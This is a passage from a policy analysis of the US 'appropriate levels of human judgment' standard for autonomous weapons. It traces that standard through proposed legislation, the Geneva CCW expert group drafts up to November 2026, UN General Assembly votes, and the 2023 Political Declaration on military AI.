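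Congress has shown that it can write a more exact limit. The same Senate bill would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". There may be disputes about what counts as the decision, but officials would not have to interpret an adjective such as "appropriate". Conventional weapons vary too much for a single prohibition, but Congress could set separate minimums for different kinds of weapon.

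Supporters of flexibility worry that a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could codify all or part of the directive and keep the Pentagon's power to waive some of it. For a more detailed law, they propose a sunset clause, so that it expires after one or two years unless Congress renews it. This would force Congress to correct mistakes, but weapons often take longer than that to develop. A programme office could design a munition under the law and field it after the law had lapsed, with only the directive left to restrain it.

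A statute would not let everyone enforce the standard either. The family in the earlier example would probably still have no claim, because the bars on suits over combat and foreign injuries would remain. Enforcement would fall mainly to Congress, which controls the Pentagon's budget and can summon its officials, and to the offices it assigns to check weapons. The Senate text would make the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

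## How the wording has fared in the Geneva talks

The standard can become an international rule only if other governments agree to it. American delegates have sought that agreement mainly in the Geneva expert group, where any one state can block a text. The group does not appear to have adopted any document containing the full phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its adopted documents include much of the thinking behind it, usually in other words.

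### The guiding principles of 2019

The expert group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The CCW's member states endorsed all eleven that November. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, the United States helped draft them and has cited them ever since.

Several of the principles match American arguments. Under them, the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. Governments should review whether new weapons are lawful, assess risks during design and testing, and consider how the technology might help armed forces obey the law. The last point echoes a March 2018 American paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes as claiming that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. These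 positions were not purely American, since almost every delegation already accepted that the law applies.

The principle added in 2019 is the closest to the Pentagon's view. It concerns "human-machine interaction", which avoids both "judgment" and "control". This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. American officials had explained "appropriate" in much the same way. The word "control" appears in the principles only in the phrase "human command and control", which describes a military hierarchy. Elsewhere in its 2019 report, the group did use the American term, concluding that "human judgement is essential" if the use of these weapons is to comply with the law, but it did not specify how much judgment is essential.

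Human Rights Watch (2019) criticised the earlier set of ten principles in March of that year. It noted that "responsibility" meant legal responsibility in one principle and, in another, what delegates had widely called human control. Governments could therefore agree to the same sentence while meaning different things by it. It also objected that the principles referred to potential policy measures without being measures themselves, and that they did not point towards a treaty, although most of the states present had asked for one.

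The complaint is valid for the earlier example of tank-hunting munitions that search 2,500 square km of populated country for 12 hours. The principles would count against that mission only because the law of war does, and they add no limit on time or area.

The United States wanted more detail that would explain existing duties or collect good practices. The United States' *Opening Statement* (2020) proposed that the group adopt conclusions on what the law requires, on the responsibility of states and individuals, and on good practices for accountability and human-machine interaction. Its *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement of 21 September, described work on how the law applies as critical to carrying out the principles on responsibility, human-machine interaction and legal review. A companion statement, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), recommended a fuller list of risks and remedies. The delegation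 argued that risk assessments could help to train commanders and operators by showing them a weapon's limitations and likely effects, which is also the purpose of the directive's training clauses.

### Two proposals with allies

Many hoped that the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021 would start negotiations on a treaty, but it did not. Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) names Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for one. American delegates suggested a non-binding code of conduct instead.

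The following March the United States brought five allies, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, into its effort with "Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". All six governments appear together in *Group of Governmental Experts*, a document list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

The paper built on the American proposals of 2020. The six governments restated duties under the law of war and added good practices meant to keep weapons behaving as their commanders and operators intend. These practices resemble the directive's clauses on realistic testing, training and displays that trained operators can understand. The paper's prohibitions, such as the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, were already part of existing law. The human role therefore appeared mainly in the good practices,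 which were voluntary.

"Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems" followed in 2023, from the same six governments and Poland. Its numbered articles resembled a treaty's, although states could also have used them in a non-binding text. The draft would again have prohibited weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It would also have prohibited designing autonomous weapons to attack civilians or to carry out attacks in which the harm to civilians would invariably be excessive.

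The sponsors' most useful clause would have required developers to make autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack can be anticipated and controlled as the law requires in the circumstances. They accepted the word "control" but applied it to the weapon's effects, which a commander can control by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a short flight, without steering the weapon or approving each target. The clause is easier to apply than the American standard because it depends on whether a particular commander can foresee what particular munitions will do. In the earlier example, the commander probably could for the small box, with fresh film and a 20-minute mission, but not for the large one. Proportionality already requires commanders to consider this before launching, and the draft would have required engineers to consider it too.

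The sponsors offered treaty-like language while the United States opposed negotiating a treaty. In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin work on a binding instrument, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. This described the talks reasonably well, but negotiation is also one way states settle definitions.

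In May 2023 the expert group adopted a report that requires states to comply with international law throughout the life of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The group also agreed that "control" over such weapons is needed to uphold the law. It left out the word "human", which let the United States join the consensus without accepting "human control", a term it had resisted since 2016.

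### The draft text and the change of administration

From 2024, the expert group worked under a mandate to develop "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates could debate the wording without first deciding whether it would be binding.

The Biden administration supported this work in the 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The United States also recommended the directive's definitions to other governments. It argued that the most important issue was whether a weapon's users can rely on it to select and engage targets. It opposed definitions based on "levels" of autonomy or on technical features because advances in technology could make them obsolete.

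The main American arguments did not change when President Trump took office in January 2025. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, US delegates repeated in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law requires no fixed standard of control, and argued that such a standard would handicap forces whose enemies accept no such limits. The allied proposal also remained in circulation, since the "Draft Articles" are among the papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

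By 18 December 2025, the expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) had a draft on which it had "provisionally found consensus", according to the draft's opening lines. Under its central sentence, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. The table compares the draft with the directive.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
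|---|---|---|
| Human role | Weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed |
| Time and area | Engagements must match the commander's intentions | States should restrict duration, area, types of target and number of engagements |
| Stopping a weapon | No explicit duty to make a munition recallable in flight | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |
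| Software that changes | New tests after changes | The weapon must not be able to alter its mission significantly without a person |
| Targets | People allowed, after the senior review | Use restricted to "military objects" |
| Displays | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" |
| Deference to machines | Training in what the autonomy can and cannot do | States should prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible |

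The two texts have a lot in common. The draft's "context-appropriate" means nearly the same as the Pentagon's "appropriate", and several of the draft's measures would require little change from a military that already follows the directive. For example, a loitering munition that destroys itself after 20 minutes could meet the clause on stopping a weapon even if the enemy had jammed its radio link.

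The draft goes further on the number of engagements, which the directive does not mention. If "objects" excludes soldiers, the clause on "military objects" would come close to the ban on targeting people that Human Rights Watch wants, but the drafters may have meant only to exclude civilian targets. Most of these measures are things that states "should" do, and the draft gives no figures for time or area.

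### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The phrase joins judgment and care, which the directive keeps in separate clauses. Adding care to the rule would improve on the standard in one way, because the rule would then apply to a commander's conduct as well as to a weapon's design.

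A commander can believe in "good faith" that a road will stay empty for 12 hours and be wrong. Under the American phrase, only "care" would require the commander to have checked, and the proposal did not specify how much checking that involves.

Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Some delegations objected to the term "human control" because it does not appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the text should restate the rules, clarify how the law applies to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures.

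Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Lieber Institute commentary quotes the American proposal in the same words, so there is little doubt about what the delegation offered. The two accounts differ on how much support the other side had. Mako and Al-Thani write that over 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or similar wording. Varella writes that over 70 states wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the draft, up from just over 40 when the week began. Her version is more specific, and it is also more plausible because a state could support negotiating from a draft that contained both "judgement" and "control" without insisting on the campaigners' phrase.

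A joint statement by 42 states in September 2025 caused similar confusion. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes it as a call for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2025), which had every reason to say that the states backed its own phrase, describes the statement as a call to begin negotiations from the draft.

### The final text of September 2026

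The United States submitted no working paper to the expert group in 2026, judging by UNODA's (2026) list. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revised draft in June and further suggestions in August. When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to a machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript.

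During that session, the wording in the paragraph on the human role changed to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. It is unclear who asked for the change. It suited the US position from March, because "human" now described the judgment and "control" stood alone, as it had in 2023.

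Türkiye, which also opposes a treaty, put its own interpretation on record on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye was the only delegation to speak when the chair invited comments. Almost all of its statement is consistent with the US position, but the United States did not say at that meeting whether it agreed.

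The chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. The description distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. According to the chair, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The 2023 US directive makes almost exactly the same distinction.

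On another point, the Geneva description is wider than American practice. The chair stated that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The Pentagon's exemptions from the senior review depend instead on intended use. A launcher that could choose its own targets, but that the Army meant to use only with an operator choosing them, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's policy but autonomous under the Geneva description.

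The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later told the committee preparing the review conference (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The consensus means only that the United States did not formally object to the text, which combined control with human judgment and left open whether its contents would ever bind anyone.

### The review conference of November 2026

The American delegation then shifted its resistance from the wording to its legal force. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed that the expert group spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian report based on a Newsweek story.

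The paper argued against a treaty. It said that states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology and military practice change, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it binds only the states that ratify it. It also said that nobody has established that autonomous weapons strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury, and that state practice shows autonomy, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians.

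The argument from speed fits poorly with a five-year timetable. The point about ratification is correct, but a non-binding text avoids the problem only by imposing no legal duties. The claim about harm depends on which weapons count. Experts told the German news agency DPA that there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. If so, the lack of proven harm shows very little. If weapons such as Phalanx count, there is a long record of use, but mostly in places with few civilians nearby.

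The United States proposed a list of prohibitions in the "Draft Articles" of 2023, but three years later it argued that autonomous weapons need no new prohibitions. The two positions are consistent only if the 2023 list restated existing law, as critics had suspected.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda on the first day with a procedural demand that no other state, including the United States, supported. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The talks lasted until the early hours of 21 November, but the member states failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. More than 100 states had wanted one, according to a Ukrainian report, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

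Countries agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States kept a binding mandate out of the decision, but it did not get the five years it wanted or a decision that the result must be non-binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

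### Votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and resolutions on autonomous weapons pass there by large majorities. The resolutions do not bind governments, but each vote records governments' positions. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | Votes in favour | US vote |
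|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152 in the Assembly | For |
| 2024 | Open consultations in New York | 166 in the Assembly | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 in the First Committee | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 in the First Committee | Unclear |

The United States moved from support to opposition in 2025, which is the clearest break between the two administrations. The change of administration may not be the only cause, because the resolutions changed too. The first two asked for a report and for meetings, while the third looked towards negotiations, which the Biden administration had also considered premature in 2023. However, a government with that view might have abstained, and the United States voted no alongside Russia. The figure for 2026 comes from the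 Red Cross and counts only supporters. The United States was very probably not among them, since in November it opposed what that resolution had requested in October.

### Whether it could serve as a shared rule

The best evidence that allies can accept the American wording is that they have adopted very similar wording themselves. According to the article on The Cove, NATO's 2021 principles on AI in defence call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The same article shows why armies that fight together want a common standard. It describes an Australian commander in a coalition operation who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's AI model, and who asks his legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own.

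Even if both governments had endorsed "appropriate" judgment, that commander would not know how much checking was enough unless they also agreed on what the phrase required. The article proposes much more specific remedies, including requiring a second person's approval for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm to civilians.

The alliance argument also gives little support to the American objection to "control". Britain, which sponsored both joint proposals, uses "appropriate human oversight" in its military AI rules and "meaningful human control" in a wider policy document. Australia, another sponsor, has reservations about "meaningful human control", but in one United Nations transcript its delegate backed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as "a pragmatic compromise". France, Germany and Italy accepted flexible wording within NATO, but they were still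 among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules in November.

The second argument for the American wording is that it follows existing law. States that have never joined the first Additional Protocol, such as the United States and Türkiye, can accept a text that explains duties they already recognise. Rules that nearly everyone accepts may influence training and procurement in more countries than a strict treaty that the main military powers refuse to sign. For example, the allied clause on anticipating effects would have engineers consider a commander's legal question years before the commander faces it.

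The objection is that such a rule would not make any government give up a weapon or mission it considers lawful. A state that thought a 12-hour search over a populated region was legal could also call its commander's judgment "appropriate". The December 2025 draft would at least oblige that state to explain why it had not restricted the area, the hours or the number of attacks, if governments came to treat the word "should" as even partly binding.

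"Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and adding "control" does not set a minimum either. The useful part of the Geneva draft is its list of measures. If the United States accepted the whole list, a text with "judgment" would restrict states almost as much as one with "control". Without the list, agreement on the word "judgment" would add nothing to the 2019 guiding principles.

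Basing an international rule on US policy is also difficult in practice because a deputy secretary can rewrite that policy. The Pentagon's revision of the directive is overdue, and the expert group's new mandate runs until 2028. If the revision drops the sentence on human judgment, American delegates will spend the rest of the mandate defending a standard that US forces no longer have to meet.

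## The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has also tried an approach that no other government can veto. On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the State Department published a "Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" for other governments to endorse. It released the declaration in The Hague, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first text contained the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the version that other governments endorsed nine months later omitted them.

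### What an endorsing government takes on

The closest thing to an official explanation of the declaration is Steene and Jenks's (2023) paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the declaration's text. They wrote the commentary to promote the declaration, so it is more useful for learning what the drafters meant than for judging whether they succeeded.

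Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration is not legally binding and does not add to states' existing obligations under international law. A government endorses it by publicly committing to it and does not have to ratify a treaty. Endorsing governments promise to implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about their implementation, and keep discussing the measures with other endorsers.

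The declaration covers far more than the directive. It applies to "military AI capabilities", which according to Steene and Jenks include payroll, recruitment and promotion software, intelligence tools and programs that help commanders decide. Targeting software like Lavender, which the directive probably does not cover, would clearly fall under the declaration. (Israel has not endorsed it.)

### February and November

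The February version of the declaration had twelve statements, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) dates the final version to 9 November 2023. That version has ten measures, lettered A to J in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It keeps ten of the original statements with changes, makes an eleventh, on continued discussions, a separate commitment, and omits the statement on nuclear weapons.

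| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" |
| Nuclear weapons | States should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using them | No mention |
| Training | People who use or approve AI should be able to make "context-informed judgments" | They should be able to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias |
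| Senior officials | Should oversee all AI with high-consequence applications | Should "effectively and appropriately" oversee AI with such applications |
| Stopping a system | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate it | States should have "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
| Chain of command | Use within a "responsible human chain of command and control" | The same words |
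| When the measures apply | "Across the life cycle" | "At relevant stages throughout the life cycle" |

The last two rows come from the opening paragraph, and beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the February wording.

Even in February, the phrase differed slightly from the American standard. The directive's sentence concerns the design of weapons and judgment over the use of force, while the February statement concerned people's conduct and treated judgment as part of exercising care, much as the Pentagon's "Responsible" principle for AI does. The statement also left out "over the use of force", which would not have suited software unrelated to force, such as payroll systems.

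The November version kept the reference to judgment only in its measure on training. Under that measure, states should train people so that they can make context-informed judgments, but no measure requires anyone to make them. An operator who understands a targeting program well but approves its proposals by reflex would breach, at most, the measure on appropriate care. Steene and Jenks read the training measure more strongly, as reinforcing that operators and commanders "must make context-informed judgments".

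### Why the words went

The best available account of why the nuclear provision was deleted is an article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. According to the article, many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. It presents the deletion as a serious loss and describes the other changes it discusses as improvements or "exceedingly minor".

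The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In September 2024 the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that again called for human control and involvement in all actions concerning nuclear weapons use, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. More than 60 countries endorsed it, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, and China refused mainly because of the nuclear wording. Many governments were therefore willing to accept nearly the same clause ten months after it was dropped from the declaration. Perhaps they found it easier to accept in a summit document than in an American one, but that is a guess.

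No official appears to have explained publicly why the drafters deleted "appropriate levels of human judgment". Steene and Jenks discuss the care measure without mentioning the deletion. The November version adds the word "appropriate" to the training measure's reference to judgments, so the drafters may have thought they were moving the idea rather than removing it.

A second possibility is that the phrase was an obstacle for governments that prefer "control". The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists Germany, Italy and Türkiye among its endorsers. Bruun and colleagues record that Germany and Italy joined 40 other states in September 2025 in a statement favouring negotiations on a new instrument, and that Türkiye abstained that December when the UN General Assembly looked towards such negotiations.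 A text that took no side between judgment and control would have been easier for all three to endorse. This explanation is also an inference, and the text supports it less than the first.

### Measured against the directive

Most of what remains has a counterpart in the directive, and the directive's version is usually more exact.

**Appropriate care.** The declaration's measure on care nearly repeats the directive's wording, but it does not tie care to the law and the rules of engagement as the directive does, though Steene and Jenks write that care "would of course include" obeying the law of armed conflict. The declaration also extends the duty to the people who develop a system. For developers, Steene and Jenks quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy in which care means considering the risks from the start of a project and trying to reduce them, while still developing AI at the pace the department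 needs. That is closer to a definition of "appropriate care" than anything in the directive, but it leaves open how to balance risk against pace.

The declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing but, unlike the directive, does not require trials against enemies who adapt. An army could claim to have followed the declaration without ever testing a weapon against decoys. The directive also requires the armed services to certify operators and to teach them and their commanders how a weapon behaves under enemy interference, while the declaration requires only that users "sufficiently understand" a system. The declaration does name automation bias, which the directive's training clauses do not.

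Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior review as an example of the oversight that the declaration expects from senior officials. But a government could meet that measure without any approval procedure, since "oversee" does not mean that anyone must approve the work before it continues. The directive, by contrast, names the officials, stages and checks. The declaration has no exemptions or waivers, however, and it would put targeting software under senior oversight if a government considered the software's uses "high-consequence", a term the declaration does not define.

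The clearest weakening between the February and November texts is in the provision on deactivating a system. The February wording closely followed the Pentagon's "Governable" principle, which the directive applies to weapons that use AI. Under it, a loitering munition would need some way to shut down if it began to behave unexpectedly, even if jamming had cut its radio link. Under the November wording, a government could rely on another safeguard instead, such as a short flight time. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that the measure covers all military AI and that safeguards should match the harm a failure could do. This is reasonable for payroll software, but the drafters could have kept the stricter rule for weapons.

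The declaration has no counterpart to the directive's limits on time and area. Its nearest measure is that AI capabilities should have "explicit, well-defined uses", but it does not require commanders to keep to those uses. A commander who sent a munition on a far longer flight than its tests covered would breach the directive, but would at most breach the declaration's general measures on care and law.

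### Endorsers and working groups

No state but the United States publicly signed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a summary of the Lawfare article from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number rose to 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news item. By March 2024 it had reached 54, including the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). No later official count seems to be public.

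More than half of the declaration's endorsers are European, but Japan, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia, Malawi and Libya have also endorsed it. China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had not done so as of March 2024, according to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*.

The only full meeting took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They divided most of the measures among three working groups:

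- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, the role of senior officials and unintended bias.

Austria worked on the declaration even though it sponsors the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and holds that the law of war already implies human control. It could do so without giving up that position because the text is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

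Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration must not be "just a piece of paper" and that its point was state practice. The Pentagon showed delegates its online toolkit for responsible AI, which other militaries can use. The full group planned to meet again in 2025.

### Since January 2025

That meeting does not appear to have taken place. Just Security reports that the process "stopped" when the administration changed. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the declaration's help to other militaries as work "previously done". Horowitz served in the administration that launched the declaration, but his account is consistent with the lack of public activity since. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) says the US moved rapidly from global leadership on military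 AI to a "more isolationist" position.

The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn the US endorsement, so the United States still officially promises to carry out the ten measures. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum seems to conflict with some of them. It treats testing as a possible barrier that a board may waive, whereas the declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. Just Security found that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

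In October 2025 the administration voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported the previous year's. It objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology and over American forces. Bruun and colleagues record that the full General Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi joining the United States in voting against it. The US objection does not apply to the declaration, which leaves every government in charge of its own AI, and no official appears to have given a separate reason for letting the declaration lapse.

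The administration had another chance to endorse principles of this kind at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. It sent a much smaller delegation than the United States had sent to Seoul, and neither the United States nor China signed the final document. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, compared with about 60 at each earlier summit. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine.

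The twenty principles in that document included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Much of this was already in the American declaration. Reuters reported in the same story that some other governments hesitated because of tension between Washington and its European allies and because the text was more concrete than earlier ones. The administration's refusal to sign therefore does not show that it rejects each principle, but it no longer seems willing to promote them abroad.

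### A common practice without a treaty

The best argument for the declaration is that it gives many armed forces the same practices without waiting for a treaty. It gained 53 further endorsers in 13 months, while the Geneva group, after years of talks, was still developing elements of a possible instrument. CNAS (2023) argued that the broad wording was a strength because it made agreement easy for many countries. A small army that wants to buy a foreign targeting program and has no AI policy can use the measures as a list of questions for the seller: what the program is for, who can audit it, how it was tested, and what happens when it behaves unexpectedly.

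The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the plan a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, and Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) was blunter. Both cover the February text, and the final one is vaguer on human judgment and on stopping a system. Six of its ten measures depend on the words "appropriate" or "appropriately", which it does not define. A government could therefore buy a targeting program without asking most of the relevant questions about it and still call its steps appropriate.

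The declaration has no outside auditor to check whether states follow it. Steene and Jenks write that its measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence personnel and is not meant to give outsiders access. Each government chooses what information to release. The GAO, by comparison, can examine the Pentagon's AI projects on behalf of Congress.

The declaration could improve practice among the states that endorsed it, although, as one sceptic quoted by TheBlaze complained, the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present". Russia and China would probably stay out of a strict treaty too. Bruun and colleagues note that some governments have argued at the UN that initiatives outside it risk fragmenting the work. Austria's involvement in both the declaration and the UN work suggests that the two can coexist.

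A more serious weakness is that the process depended on one government to run it. The declaration commits its endorsers to continued discussions but sets no schedule and creates no office to arrange them. Any endorsing government could call the next meeting, but none appears to have done so. The Geneva group, by contrast, kept meeting through the change of US administration because its member states had given it a mandate.
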